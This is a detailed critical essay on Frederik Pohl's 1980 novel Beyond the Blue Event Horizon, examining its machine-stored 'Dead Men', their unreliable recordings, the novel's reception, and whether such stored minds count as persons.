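# Stored minds in Frederik Pohl's Beyond the Blue Event Horizon (1980)

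## The novel and the place of the Dead Men in it

*Beyond the Blue Event Horizon* (1980) is a science fiction novel by the American writer Frederik Pohl. It is the second book in his series about the Heechee, a vanished alien species whose ships and machines humans use without understanding them. Its explorers find the Dead Men, machine recordings of dead human spacefarers, both men and women, that still talk, though mostly incoherently. One of the main characters grew up with almost no other company. Near the end, a Dead Man named Henrietta reveals much about how Heechee technology works.

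### Pohl and *Gateway*

Pohl (1919–2013) spent more than seventy years in science fiction as a fan, literary agent, editor and author. He made his name in the 1950s with satire, above all *The Space Merchants* (1953), written with C. M. Kornbluth, and edited the magazines *Galaxy* and *If* through most of the 1960s. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Pohl, Frederik*, his longer fiction improved sharply once he stopped editing full-time, and *Gateway* (1977), the first Heechee novel, is almost certainly his best. It won the Hugo and the Nebula, the field's two best-known awards.

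Gateway is an asteroid that the Heechee hollowed out and left stocked with nearly a thousand small starships. Humans can launch the ships, but nobody knows where a given setting leads, how long the trip will take, or whether the food will last. Prospectors are people who go anyway, hoping for a reward. Terry Bisson, who wrote the introduction to a one-volume German edition of the Heechee novels, considered it a mark of Pohl's satiric genius that humans first cross interstellar space for loot.

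The hero, Robinette Broadhead, is a poor miner who wins a lottery and buys a one-way ticket to Gateway. On his third trip, two ships carrying ten people in total come out too close to a black hole. The crews decide to crowd into one ship and thrust the other toward the hole, which should push the first hard enough to escape. When time runs out, Broadhead is alone in the wrong ship, but his is the one that breaks free. The other nine are left behind, including Gelle-Klara Moynlin, the woman he loves, and he collects everyone's bonus. Years later, a psychoanalyst program named Sigfrid helps him face both what he did and the likelihood that Klara is still alive, because time runs so slowly near a black hole that hardly any has passed for her.

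### The Food Factory and the boy

In the second novel, Broadhead is a multimillionaire who has been married for five years to Essie, a gifted programmer. Earth has eleven billion people and is running out of food. Broadhead has put money into exploring Heechee objects in and near the solar system, partly to feed the hungry and partly, though he avoids admitting it, to learn enough to get Klara back.

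The most promising of these objects is the Food Factory, a Heechee machine in the Oort cloud, the shell of comets far beyond the planets. It makes food from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the comets' frozen gases. A lone prospector, Trish Bover, had come across it years earlier. She could not get her ship to leave again, so she aimed its small lander at the sun, swallowed her pills and shut herself in the freezer. Technicians worked out from her photographs what she had found, but she never knew.

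Broadhead's expedition is a single family. Payter Herter, an old food chemist, has put in his savings to get them aboard. His elder daughter Lurvy, the pilot, flew five missions from Gateway and came back nearly broke. Her husband, Paul Hall, is a structural engineer, and her half-sister Janine is fourteen. They spend three and a half years quarrelling in a cramped human-made ship with a slow-witted computer called Vera. They plan to bolt rockets to the Factory and push it home. But the Factory still works after half a million years, and whenever they push, it pushes back just hard enough to stay on course. They are arguing about whether to go home with what they can carry when Janine runs into a boy.

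Wan is fifteen. His mother, Elfega Zamorra, was a Gateway prospector who lost her husband on one mission, went out again alone and pregnant, and never returned. Her ship took her to a much larger Heechee station, where Wan grew up. She and the man he remembers as his father disappeared when he was four. Neither is among the Dead Men, and Paul, who finds out the mother's name, cannot tell Wan why.

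Since then the Dead Men have been his only friends. Their voices come from behind a wall of panels. To talk to one, he sits at a console, puts on a headset and dials the one he wants by number. He has learned German, Russian, Cantonese and Finnish from them. Once or twice a year, when they remember, they use a small mobile machine to catch him and give him a medical examination, sometimes with a filling or a vitamin shot. They once fitted him with glasses, which he refuses to wear. He gets clothes and books by raiding the part of the station where the Old Ones live. He despises and fears these bearded, heavy-jawed inhabitants, who once caught his father. His father came back shaking.

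### The dreaming couch and the fever

For more than eleven years Wan has shuttled between the station and the Food Factory, which he calls the outpost, to use its dreaming couch, a cocoon of metal mesh where he can lie down and feel part of a million families. He does not know that the couch transmits as well as receives, and that his dreams reach Earth as a fever of the mind. About every 130 days, for a decade, nearly everyone on Earth has turned lustful, listless, terrified or merely cheerful at once, depending on what he was dreaming. During these fevers people crash vehicles and abandon machinery, and thousands die.

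The worst attack so far comes just after Wan meets the family. He has never been exposed to ordinary germs, so he falls ill and crawls into the couch to rest. For an hour and fifty-one minutes, everyone on Earth shares his delirium. A bus crushes Essie in Arizona, her heart stops, and doctors barely revive her. Her slow recovery keeps Broadhead at her side for much of the book.

The same attack reveals the fever's source. Broadhead's science program, Albert Einstein, points out that the fever struck Earth just as pictures of Wan in the couch arrived from the Factory. The pictures had travelled at the speed of light, so the fever must have done so too. Albert also guesses that a Heechee scientist could have used such a couch to look in on a developing species every thousand years or so. According to the plot summary in *The Heechee Series by Frederik Pohl* (Wilcox, 2019), Broadhead later learns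 that the Heechee had indeed watched Earth through a dream couch.

Janine then briefly tries the couch herself, against orders, and sends a mild wave of feeling over the Earth. Her father dismantles the couch but keeps the parts, which has consequences later.

### Heechee Heaven, the capture and the rescue

Wan offers to take the visitors to his home, where he says everything is better. Paul says Wan makes it sound like heaven, and the family calls the place Heechee Heaven from then on. Somebody has to stay behind to relay messages to Earth, and Lurvy decides it must be Payter. The others leave with the only mobile medical unit.

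Heechee Heaven is lemon-shaped, more than a kilometre long, and slowly spinning. Coloured lights in the walls mark its districts. The red corridors have food and are fairly safe, the green ones have broken down, and the gold ones belong to the Old Ones. The Dead Men's room is in the blue district, which is cold and very old, and which Wan would avoid if he had anyone else to talk to. The room has eight sides and three Heechee seats, two of them broken, and one wall is stained where Wan has spat at voices that bored him.

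The explorers question the Dead Men but get few coherent answers. They also set up cameras to watch the Old Ones, whom they take for Heechee, perhaps degenerate ones. The Old Ones smash a camera. When the four go to replace it, they find heaps of prayer fans, the most common Heechee objects, which people on Earth buy as curios. Wan shows them that the fans are recordings and a reader on the wall will play them. Lurvy sends Paul back to the Dead Men's room with a load of fans. The Old Ones capture her, Janine and Wan.

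In captivity, each of the three has to lie in a machine like the dreaming couch and relive the memories of dozens of dead Old Ones. The earliest memory, from an australopithecine that the Heechee took from Earth more than half a million years ago, shows that the Old Ones descend from these early relatives of humans. The Heechee left the creature's descendants on the station, hoping they would grow more intelligent. The Oldest One, the machine-stored mind of an ancient Old One, is in charge of them, and the living Old Ones fear it as a god.

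The messages stop after the capture. Payter, alone at the Food Factory without medical equipment, doubts that he would survive the four-year trip home and goes mad. He reconnects the couch, sends Earth an ultimatum and sets off the worst fever yet. Essie has recovered by now and tells Broadhead to go. He steals a Heechee ship on the Moon and fills it with weapons for use against the Old Ones and computer equipment for questioning the Dead Men. He joins Paul at Heechee Heaven, and they free the captives with stun rifles.

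The Oldest One, unsure what to do about the intruders, has meanwhile started moving the whole station toward the centre of the galaxy to ask its makers for advice. Broadhead and Paul overpower it but still do not know how to steer, so they turn to Henrietta. Essie has written a program that imitates Henrietta's husband, and they use it to trick her into explaining how a lot of the Heechee equipment works. They bring Heechee Heaven into orbit around the Earth, and Broadhead becomes the richest man in the solar system.

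The last chapter follows Captain, a Heechee who once led the australopithecine project. He and his whole species are hiding inside a black hole at the galactic centre, where they fled after discovering that some other power was tampering with the universe. Captain hopes that the australopithecines, and about fifteen other species the Heechee have fostered, will one day spread among the stars and stand between the Heechee and that power.

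### Where the Dead Men are

The Dead Men are in the main station, but the explorers first hear one of them on the Food Factory. Wan leads the family to the room with the couch, keys in number 112, and gets a lecture on curious numbers from Tiny Jim, his favourite Dead Man. When Paul asks where Tiny Jim is, Wan says he is in the main station. Payter realises at once that Wan must have a faster-than-light radio, because the boy is talking with no noticeable delay to a voice many weeks' travel away. Humans have no such radio, and Payter next thinks of the bonus.

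| Between | By ship | By signal |
|---|---|---|
| Earth and the Food Factory | Three and a half years in a human-made ship | 25 days each way, at the speed of light |
| The Food Factory and Heechee Heaven | About seven weeks in Wan's Heechee ship | Live conversation by faster-than-light radio |

The figure of seven weeks is Wan's estimate. Lurvy's log is consistent with it, since she records the halfway point of the voyage a little over 24 days after departure. The travel time doesn't indicate the distance, because a Heechee ship travels faster than light.

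The couch room at the Food Factory has two communication channels. The couch's signal takes 25 days to reach Earth. The radio reaches the Dead Men instantly, but it carries only sound until Paul rigs up a way to send still pictures. After the party moves to Heechee Heaven, all its reports go over the Dead Men's radio to Payter, who sends them on to Earth at the speed of light. As a result, everything Broadhead hears is at least 25 days old, and he hears nothing more from the explorers once the Old Ones have taken them.

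The explanation for why so many prospectors died in this remote spot begins in *Gateway*. Albert suspects that when a Heechee ship docks at a working Heechee station, its controls unlock, and a pilot who does not know this cannot get home. Wilcox similarly says that some of the prospectors who never came back had made one-way trips to Heechee artifacts that their ships would not leave. Machines there later made imperfect recordings of some of them.

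### Who tells the story

Broadhead narrates his own chapters in the first person. Pohl tells most of the explorers' story in the third person, from the viewpoint of Wan, Janine or Lurvy, but Paul Hall narrates the arrival at the Food Factory in a sort of diary.

The opening chapter follows Wan, a lonely boy. In Macmillan's extract, he says goodbye to the Dead Men before a trip and tries to talk to three of them in turn. Number fifty-seven, Henrietta, drifts from astrophysics to an affair between people called Arnold and Doris. Number fourteen is lecturing on T. S. Eliot and ignores him. Tiny Jim knows who he is, tells him a long story and then admits that he made it up. The chapter contains neither the word "Heechee" nor the word "computer", and a new reader has no explanation of Wan or the strange voices behind the wall.

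Pohl introduces the Dead Men as characters, tiresome and rather sad, before anyone in the novel offers theories about stored minds. The people who later offer them know less about the Dead Men than the reader does. When the family asks whether the Dead Men are computers, Wan has to ask what a computer is. He thinks of Vera, the family's computer, as "a thing like a Dead Man, but which had never been alive". On Earth, Albert has to search old mission records to establish that Arnold was Henrietta's husband and Doris the pilot of their ship, but the reader has already heard Henrietta sobbing about both of them.

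### Publication and reception

Del Rey, an imprint of Ballantine, published *Beyond the Blue Event Horizon* in hardcover in February 1980. Author Wars' page on the novel lists a review by Tom Easton in the September 1980 issue of *Analog*, a leading science fiction magazine. SFWA's page on the novel lists it as a nominee for the Nebula for best novel of 1980. In 1981 it was a Hugo finalist and came second to Joan Vinge's *The Snow Queen* in the *Locus* readers' poll.

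Later critics have mostly compared the novel with *Gateway*, and they disagree about it. In a review of the third novel, *Heechee Rendezvous*, Kirkus Reviews (1984) called the first book "flawed, brilliant" and the second "disappointing". It gave the second book only that one adjective, but its main complaint about the third, that it has too many ideas to fit together, may well hint at what had disappointed the reviewer before. Bisson called the second novel "even more daring, and more difficult" than the first, though he was introducing an edition of the series, where praise is expected. His summary is also a little loose, since he makes Broadhead a background character even though Broadhead narrates his own chapters and leads the rescue. Bisson mentions the psychic plague but not the Dead Men.

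A reader who reviewed the novel on Worlds Without End in 2012 enjoyed the hard science and the wider scope, but agreed with many critics that the book falls short of *Gateway* and wished that it stood better on its own.

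## How the dead prospectors were recorded and why the copies fail

The prospectors are dead by the time Broadhead's explorers arrive, so the party has to work out how the station came to hold their minds. Most of the explanation comes from Albert, on Earth, who has only the old Gateway files and a few conversations with the Dead Men to work from.

### From the stranded ship to the console

The process starts with the unlocked controls that, in Albert's theory, strand a pilot at a working Heechee station. Henrietta's crew docked after a twenty-two-day flight and, by her account, the station's occupants then captured them. Others may have been captured too. The cell where the Old Ones later put Lurvy, Janine and Wan contains old clothing, a chess set, dried-out rations and a thick roll of Brazilian money in the toe of a shoe.

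After the prospectors died, a machine read the chemistry of their brains and copied it into some other medium, which Albert guesses was a set of chemical analogues. Each copy has a voice and a number. Tiny Jim's number, 112, is the only three-digit one Wan has, so the list must have gaps. Tiny Jim has told Wan that some of the Dead Men are no longer there.

### Albert's estimates

When Broadhead first asks how dead prospectors could be talking, Albert answers with probabilities.

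| Method | Albert's estimate |
|---|---|
| Storage of the whole brain | No more than 0.1 |
| Readout of the chemicals in which the brain stores memory | 0.3 |
| Prospectors dictating all their memories onto tape | 0.001 at most |
| A direct mental link, or telepathy | About the same |
| Some unknown means | More than 0.5 |

Albert's probabilities add up to one only if some unknown means gets about 0.6. So chemical readout is his best single guess, but he thinks it is more likely wrong than right. He also warns that he has too little data.

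By dinner that day he is "rather sure" that it was chemical readout. He doesn't say what changed his mind. The only new evidence he mentions is some conversations with the Dead Men, relayed from the Food Factory, in which they often answer irrationally. He also admits that Essie, on Broadhead's instructions, programmed him to draw large conclusions from little data, and that he can't defend all of them. He is much more confident than his evidence justifies, though the novel gives no strong reason to doubt him on this point.

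Albert has two explanations for the madness, and both could be true. The machine may have copied the prospectors' minds imperfectly, or their brains may have already started to decay. He thinks the prospectors died naturally, which would have spoiled their brain chemistry before the machine could read it.

The second is less certain, because Albert says only as an opinion that the deaths were natural, and the Dead Men give some reason to question it. Henrietta says the occupants captured her, and Tiny Jim warns that they kill castaways. But Tiny Jim is a habitual liar, and the Old Ones did let Wan's father go.

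Albert infers that the machine was not designed for Heechee brains, because it could read human ones. He assumes that memories and skills are stored in the brain as complex molecules called peptides. Heechee chemistry was broadly like ours, since they breathed similar air and ate similar food, but he thinks it very unlikely that both species would have the same compound for playing a Stradivarius well, or even for toilet training.

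Broadhead asks how the Heechee could have known about human brains, and Albert has nothing to add. The likely answer comes later, when the captives learn that the Old Ones descend from australopithecines. A machine built to record Old Ones would suit a human brain fairly well but perhaps not exactly, which might also help explain the poor copies. Wilcox notes that the Heechee stored their own dead in much the same way, but this doesn't contradict Albert, because they could have used different equipment for themselves.

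### Three prospectors and their failings

In Macmillan's extract, Wan finds that every Dead Man has favourite subjects, as though each "had been frozen with one big thought in his mind". Their other faults vary. By the time Broadhead flies to Brasilia, his people have identified four of them as real prospectors. Three have names in the explorers' reports.

Number 57 is Henrietta Meacham, an astrophysicist who flew with her husband, Arnold, and their pilot, Doris Filgren. Wan has often asked her about the woman's part in sex, and she always answers, even when she won't talk about anything else. But her mind runs in a loop, and whatever she starts to say, she nearly always ends up crying over Arnold and Doris.

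Albert finds that what she says makes sense once he removes the sexual remarks. She mentions a radio source at the centre of the galaxy, a giant elliptical galaxy and the average speed of globular clusters. He thinks she is referring to an old dispute about whether the universe began with a big bang or has always been much the same. Much of her knowledge seems to have survived, but she can't concentrate on it.

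Willard taught English, embezzled from a students' fund to pay his way to Gateway, and came to Heechee Heaven on his first flight. He is almost certainly number 14, whom Wan calls Doc. In the opening chapter he gives a sensible lecture on T. S. Eliot, quoting a line about "a pair of ragged claws" and explaining why Eliot chose claws and not a whole crab. But he isn't addressing anyone, and Wan can only listen or switch him off.

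Tiny Jim was James Cornwell, a pilot from Venus. Unlike the other two, he usually listens and replies, and Wan calls him the best of the Dead Men. But he makes things up. In the opening chapter he tells a long story about a girl he met on a train, then takes it back when Wan asks if it is true. He also tells the explorers about a planet whose rulers collect sewage only from honest and hard-working citizens, a story he says is "metaphorically" true.

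He is no more reliable when he vouches for what he says. To persuade Wan that rape is a bad idea, he lists seven fractions, one for each thing that might spoil it, and concludes that the odds are better than six to one against full enjoyment. He swears that every word is true, but the fractions add up to about 0.81, which makes the odds a little over four to one. Combining them correctly as independent risks would make the odds lower still.

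### Read-only memories, used as a radio

Lurvy comes to think of the Dead Men as "basically read-only memories, interactive but limited". A read-only memory is a computer store whose contents can be read but not changed. This fits Henrietta, who is still thirty-eight and furious with Arnold. Nothing anyone tells her seems to make a difference. When Lurvy suggests telling the Dead Men that visitors are coming, Wan similarly says they won't know, because they aren't alive and have no sense of time.

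It fits Tiny Jim less well. He knows Wan and what Wan likes to talk about, and he tries to check whether he has already told Wan a joke. The Dead Men also sometimes remember that Wan is due for a medical examination. A recording of a man who had never met Wan could not contain any of this, so the system must be able to store new information. Lurvy's qualifier "basically" allows for this.

The explorers then make matters worse by sending all their messages through the Dead Men's circuits, which weren't designed for this and get scrambled. Wan dials Tiny Jim but gets Henrietta or Willard, and once a shaking whisper he has never heard before. Henrietta urges them to go to the gold corridors, and Tiny Jim interrupts to say they will be killed.

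The radio link may already have been garbling the Dead Men before the explorers arrived. After Tiny Jim rambles on to the family at the Food Factory, Wan apologises and says this is why he doesn't usually talk to Tiny Jim from there. If the link does garble the Dead Men, it also weakens Albert's diagnosis. Albert knows them only through radio conversations, so he can't easily tell whether the fault is in the recordings or the link.

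### Tiny Jim's gosh numbers

The ramble that Wan apologises for is about what Tiny Jim calls gosh numbers. A gosh number represents more than one quantity, and anyone who notices the coincidence says "Gosh". Minus forty is one, because it is the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Half a degree is another, because the sun and the moon both look about that wide from Earth.

Tiny Jim tells Wan to write a paragraph on each number, which sounds more like Willard than a pilot from Venus. The two may have been mixed up, though Tiny Jim is also capable of acting like a teacher.

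He is right about 2025:

1³ + 2³ + 3³ + … + 9³ = 2025 = 45² = (1 + 2 + 3 + … + 9)²

The sum of the first *n* cubes is always the square of the sum of the first *n* whole numbers, so this isn't really a coincidence. The results for *n* = 2 (9) and *n* = 3 (36) are just as remarkable.

He goes wrong with 137, which he leaves out until Wan reminds him. He says that the decimals of 1/137 begin 007, James Bond's number, and also that the first eight are 07299270, which reads the same in both directions. Both can't be true, since one of these numbers starts 0.007 and the other 0.07. The correct value is

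1/137 = 0.00729927 00729927 …

Bond's number and the palindrome are both there, but the palindrome starts at the second decimal place, so Tiny Jim has left out a zero.

The physics is also imprecise. He is interested in 137 because of the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. Its measured value is nearer to 1/137.036, and the digits form a palindrome only if that is rounded to 1/137. He concludes from these digits that the universe is deadly and two-faced. Then he wonders whether he has it upside down and the universe is "kind and uneven", and asks Wan to help him interpret the symbol. Wan, who is falling ill, cuts him off.

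### Questioning Henrietta

People on Earth want to know what the Dead Men remember, but they are too far away to hold a conversation with them. Vera, at the Food Factory, can talk to the Dead Men without delay but is too limited to cope when they misunderstand, refuse to answer or rave. The computers on Earth therefore write an interrogation program and send it to Vera to run.

The program works briefly. Paul dials Henrietta and asks who she is. "I am a computer analog," she says firmly, and gives her married name, her mission, her degrees, her capture and her age at death. When she reaches Doris, she hesitates, tries several times to finish the sentence and starts to sob. Paul turns her off. "Well, it doesn't last," he says. The program has helped her say who she was, but it hasn't cured her obsession, which Essie later exploits with an imitation of Arnold.

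Her account also differs from the records. She says she has a Ph.D. from the University of Pennsylvania. Albert says she never finished it. When she defended her dissertation, the examiners told her it was more psychology than physics, and she went to Gateway instead. The discrepancy could come from damage to the recording, but the recording could just as well be an accurate copy of a woman who lied about her degree or wished she had it.

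She is also inconsistent about Doris. In the opening chapter she complains that Doris was half Arnold's age. Now she says Doris was two years older than herself, which would make Doris forty and Arnold eighty. Jealousy is probably enough to explain the inconsistency.

The mission number is harder to explain. Henrietta gives it as Orbit 74, Day 19, but the Gateway file on the Meachams and Filgren lists Voyage 081D31. The number 074D19 belongs to Trish Bover, who gives it at the start of her last report. Henrietta has no reason to use it. Vera has a copy of Trish's tape, so the number might have got into Henrietta's answers during the questioning, but Paul doesn't notice anything odd.

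Henrietta's official orbit number, 81, is also strange. Albert seems to count her mission among the earliest from Gateway, while Trish flew only about five years before the story. If the orbits are numbered in order, Henrietta's number should be lower than Trish's.

The simplest explanation is that Pohl lost track of his own mission numbers. He may also have dropped Tiny Jim's zero and forgotten that Henrietta had not finished her doctorate. Misprints are also possible, particularly in electronic copies, so it would be wise to check a printed edition before treating these passages as clues to how the recordings decay.

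### The prayer fans

Scientists on Earth have studied prayer fans for decades without learning what they are for. Wan has always known, and he calls them books. When he puts one into the reader, a coloured cloud forms around it. An open book with vertical lines of characters appears in the cloud, and a human voice reads aloud what Lurvy thinks are Japanese haiku.

Wan sorts the fans into two kinds. The good ones are copies of human books and tapes. He ignores the others, which are much older and sometimes chipped. These show bright lines that twist around one another in three dimensions, with a noise like a mosquito. Lurvy takes them for Heechee books and wants as many as the party can carry.

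At the Food Factory, Payter sees the pictures come in and runs to try the fans. He puts six into a reader before he suspects it may be broken. The next reader shows him a television programme with masked dancers and a song from before Janine was born, then an old film, a slim volume of poems by "someone named Eliot" and some pornography. He realises that these things belonged to dead prospectors; the book of poems may well have been Willard's.

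According to Wan, Tiny Jim says that the fans hold the Dead Men, including those no longer at the console, as well as their libraries. The explorers have seen that the fans hold books, but they have only Tiny Jim's word that the fans also hold minds. If he is right, Lurvy's comparison with read-only memory is nearly literal, and the missing Dead Men may still be somewhere in the heaps of fans in the gold corridors.

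Broadhead hears about the fans from a senator in Brasilia. He is about to say that somebody should buy every fan on the market, but decides the idea is too good to share even with a friend. He stops in the outer office and orders his own people to do it.

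## Whether the stored minds count as persons

Payter asks Wan, a fifteen-year-old who has just met his first strangers, whether there are other people on the main station. Wan replies that it "would depend, would it not, on how one defines 'person'". He says that no other living humans are there and that the Dead Men come closest. Few of the adults in the novel give as much thought to what counts as a person.

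### Alive, or once alive

Wan later says that the Dead Men are not alive and have no sense of time. Janine, who is jealous of them, asks why he likes them so much. He says that they are his friends, and that although they often lie and he can't always take them seriously, they never make him feel afraid. When he shows the party their room, he says they live behind the wall, "if 'live' is the right word for what they do".

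Wan's denial is weak evidence, because he doesn't understand living people very well either. When Paul tells him that his dreams have killed thousands and that he could save millions, the numbers mean nothing to him, since he is still getting used to a company of five. He may also be wrong that the stored minds have no sense of time. In the opening chapter, when he tells Tiny Jim that he has to leave and doesn't have much time, Tiny Jim cackles, "You don't have anything else!", a joke that a mind with no sense of time probably could not make.

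Albert's view is more careful. He tells Broadhead that the Dead Men are, or were, human beings, and Broadhead asks whether they were alive. Albert says yes, at least in the sense that a tape of the tenor Enrico Caruso carries what was once a living man's voice. He adds that whether they are alive now is "a matter of definition", and that Broadhead might ask the same question about Albert himself. Broadhead thinks for a minute, then asks why the Dead Men are so crazy.

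The Caruso comparison concerns only what the Dead Men were in the past. It would also suit Willard as he is now, since he lectures on Eliot whether or not anyone is listening, but it would not suit Tiny Jim. Unlike a tape, which gives every listener the same performance, Tiny Jim recognises Wan, changes the subject when Wan complains and sulks when Wan is rude.

Albert is right that "alive" is partly a matter of definition. The Dead Men don't eat, grow or breathe, so people could reasonably disagree about whether they are alive. But a definition can't settle whether Henrietta suffers when she cries over Arnold. If she does, she has a moral claim on the people who make her cry, whether or not they consider her alive.

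Albert, too, might or might not feel anything, although the Caruso comparison doesn't apply to him because he imitates a dead physicist without being a recording of one. He talks far more sensibly than Henrietta does, but this proves very little about what either of them feels, since a program could converse perfectly without feeling anything and a damaged recording could be miserable while talking nonsense.

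Henrietta's testimony is weak evidence against her being a person. In her most lucid moment she calls herself a "computer analog" and speaks of the time when she was alive, but an interrogation program is steadying her, and she may have picked up the phrase from it. Even if the phrase is her own, she is conceding only that she has died. She still says "I" and "my husband", and she is still hurt by what he did.

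### Tiny Jim's hopes

The best evidence that the stored minds are persons is in Pohl's opening chapter. Tiny Jim asks whether it is really Wan calling, and Wan calls the question foolish, since nobody else could be. Tiny Jim replies, "One keeps on hoping, Wan," and seems to be hoping for somebody else.

When other people do come, Wan introduces Lurvy, Janine and Paul to Tiny Jim and tells him to say hello. After a long pause, Tiny Jim asks, "Are there other living human beings here?" Wan says that he has just told him so. After another long pause, Tiny Jim sadly says goodbye to Wan and will not speak again, however much Wan shouts and spits.

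Pohl doesn't explain Tiny Jim's goodbye. Tiny Jim may think that he has lost Wan to living friends, or he may be grieving for the newcomers, since he later warns that the occupants kill castaways. The goodbye could also be a fault, since the machine has many. It isn't final, because he talks again later. But the first two explanations fit what he says and when he says it, and it would be quite a coincidence if a random fault did too.

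The Dead Men's care for Wan is weaker evidence of personhood than it seems. They check his health, remind him to study and tell him that polite people bathe. But Vera, the family's limited computer, also diagnoses Payter's food poisoning and makes pills for him, and nobody thinks she is fond of him. The Dead Men also keep urging Wan to go into the gold corridors, where his father was caught. They may be careless guardians, or the station may have a medical routine that operates through them.

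Pohl's narrator is inconsistent about whether the stored minds are persons. He calls Tiny Jim a "bodiless mind" and "it", and describes it sorting through a stock of things to say. Soon afterwards Tiny Jim is "he", speaks kindly, and would be trying not to laugh if he had a face. The chapter ends with Wan disconnecting all the Dead Men and stamping off to his ship. Wan doesn't realise that he is being rude to his only friends, and it "had never occurred to him that their feelings mattered". Since Wan isn't thinking this, it must be the narrator's own opinion, and the narrator takes for granted that the Dead Men have feelings.

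### How people treat them

Wan dials the Dead Men when he is bored and cuts them off when he tires of them. This probably does them no great harm. He can hear them clicking and humming behind the wall before he dials anyone, so cutting them off seems more like hanging up a telephone than putting someone to sleep. He once considers turning Tiny Jim off as a punishment, but isn't sure whether he would be punishing Tiny Jim or himself.

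The spitting is more revealing. He learned it from the Old Ones, and he aims at the spot where he has decided a particular Dead Man lives. He orders Tiny Jim to tell the visitors something interesting or be spat on again. "I wish you would be more respectful," Tiny Jim sighs, and obeys. The threat treats Tiny Jim as a person rather than a tape recorder, and Tiny Jim responds as a person would, by asking for respect.

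The adults are more polite, but they want much more. Earth repeatedly orders Payter to question the Dead Men about the Heechee drive and the control panels. The explorers must also find out what the Dead Men remember of their missions and how living prospectors became stored programs. None of these orders concerns the Dead Men's welfare.

The explorers keep sending their messages through the Dead Men's circuits, although they know that this is scrambling the Dead Men. After the capture, Albert reports that the Dead Men have gone haywire and make no sense. Broadhead is worried about Essie and hardly takes it in. If the Dead Men are persons, this unintended harm may be the worst thing that anyone does to them.

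### The false Arnold

The trick on Henrietta comes after the rescue, when nobody aboard the moving station knows how to steer it. Henrietta may know, but she keeps breaking down over Arnold and Doris.

Essie's solution is to write a program that imitates Henrietta's husband, Arnold, and have it ask the questions. She is good at this kind of imitation and has already written a program that takes calls in Broadhead's place. Henrietta tells the new program how much of the Heechee equipment works.

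There is a decent excuse for lying to Henrietta, since five people were in danger and the lie may not have harmed her. It may even have pleased her, because the man she had been crying over was finally paying attention to her. But Essie was on Earth, so she had presumably written the program before Broadhead left, when nobody knew the station would be moving. The deception was part of the plan for questioning the Dead Men, and the emergency only made it urgent.

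The trick is also hard to excuse on the grounds that nobody is there to deceive, because the program works through Henrietta's continuing love for Arnold, or at least her still wanting something from him. Arnold's voice may be only a password that gets a damaged machine past the point where it sticks, but anyone who argues this would still need to explain why his voice in particular works.

The false Arnold also gets Henrietta to give up, for nothing, the kind of knowledge she died hoping to sell. In the opening chapter she sobs that she and Arnold could have been heroes, with a grant of ten million dollars or more, and "who knows what they'd pay for the drive?" The real Arnold has a smaller grievance, since Essie uses his name and marriage without his consent.

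The trick leads to a safe return and a fortune, and no one is punished for it. Yet Pohl began the book by criticising a lonely boy for forgetting that the Dead Men had feelings, while the adults know about Henrietta's feelings and make use of them.

### The Oldest One

The Oldest One shows what a stored mind can be when it works properly and has power. It was once flesh and blood, and it remembers lying helpless while needles put it to sleep and whirling knives were ready to open its skull. Its makers apparently recorded it from a living brain. If Albert is right that decay helped to spoil the Dead Men, this could be one reason it is so much saner than they are.

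The Oldest One spends most of its time switched off, because a stored personality lasts only a few thousand years awake, and its plans will take longer. The Old Ones wake it by calling its name. Its hearing comes on first. If it decides the matter deserves more attention, it turns on its eyes and short-term memory. If not, it may punish whoever woke it. Wan can rouse a Dead Man by spitting at a wall, but the leader of the Old Ones trembles and sweats when he tells the Oldest One that they have captured intruders.

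The Oldest One's latest nap has lasted less than ten years. It checks reports from all over the station, including one of unusual activity among the stored minds, probably caused by the explorers' questioning. Then it searches its memory for precedents and touches the captives with long metal feelers. Their screams don't interest it. It notes that they are healthy, intelligent and able to use tools, and concludes that they are "his to employ as he saw fit".

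Both this and the Oldest One's use of other stored minds are uncomfortably close to how people on Earth think about the Dead Men. The Old Ones' language changes over the centuries, so every dozen generations the Oldest One stores one or two of them as translators. They are "nothing but translators", because it thinks its subjects are not much use for anything else. It also plans to talk to the captives through the stored minds of earlier intruders. Lurvy wonders what the Dead Men were designed for, and this is the most likely answer.

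Albert tells Broadhead that not all of the Dead Men are human, and that some of the minds in the storage circuits are almost human but use language badly. He is using the name "Dead Men" loosely, since it refers to the human prospectors. The other minds are presumably the Oldest One's translators.

Pohl tells this part of the story from the Oldest One's point of view. It knows that its judgment has been failing for thousands of years, and it doesn't know what the penalty for a mistake will be and doesn't want to find out. So in Pohl's universe a machine can hold a mind that feels fear. This doesn't prove that Henrietta feels anything, since her recording is much worse, but her being in a machine doesn't rule it out.

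Its uncertainty contributes to its defeat, because Broadhead and Paul overpower it while it is on its way to ask the Heechee for advice.

### Frozen, revived and slowed down

Several living or half-living people in the novel raise similar questions, and most of them have somebody to stand up for them.

| Character | Condition | Can she speak for herself? | Who speaks up for her? |
|---|---|---|---|
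| Trish Bover | Frozen in her lander | No | Her husband, in court |
| Essie | Dead for a time, then revived | Yes | Her doctor and Broadhead |
| Klara | In slowed time at a black hole | No | Broadhead |
| Henrietta | A recording of a dead woman | Sometimes | None of her questioners |

Trish Bover, the prospector who discovered the Food Factory, asked whoever found her to defrost her and remember her award. When Wan asks if she is dead, Paul says that she is probably not alive, but that somebody might be able to revive her. Characters keep calling Hanson Bover her widower, or perhaps her husband.

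Hanson, who has had himself appointed conservator of her assets, sues Broadhead, the explorers and the companies behind the expedition for her share of the profits. A conservator usually manages property for a living person who can't, so at least one court seems willing to treat her as something other than dead.

Broadhead first answers that Trish gets nothing because she signed the standard contract and didn't come back. Morton, his legal program, is less sure. He cites a tightrope walker with a fifty-thousand-dollar contract to cross Niagara Falls, who fell off halfway but still counted as having performed. Trish's lawyer argues that she may have completed her mission because she filed a mission report. A judge who has had a bad attack of the fever rules for Hanson without a trial.

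Broadhead then visits Hanson in a shantytown outside Brasilia, where Hanson breeds rabbits in an old trailer and lives with a young woman and a baby. Broadhead offers him a million dollars and half of his own interest in the expedition, but Hanson turns it down. He has said before that Trish paid for whatever comes out of this, and that he has to protect her rights because she can't. But when Hanson brings up Klara, Broadhead loses his temper and shouts that he wants to get her out of where he put her. Hanson accepts the offer that day, with the message "Maybe he does understand after all." Within hours Payter threatens the Earth with the couch, and Broadhead assumes the Gateway Corporation will take over and the deal is off.

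Broadhead's argument against Trish is awkward for him. Gateway's rules divide a mission's earnings equally among the survivors, and he became rich as the only survivor of his mission. But Albert thinks that Klara has hardly had time to die and may not yet know that Broadhead has gone. If she and the others are alive, he wasn't the only survivor, even though only he came back.

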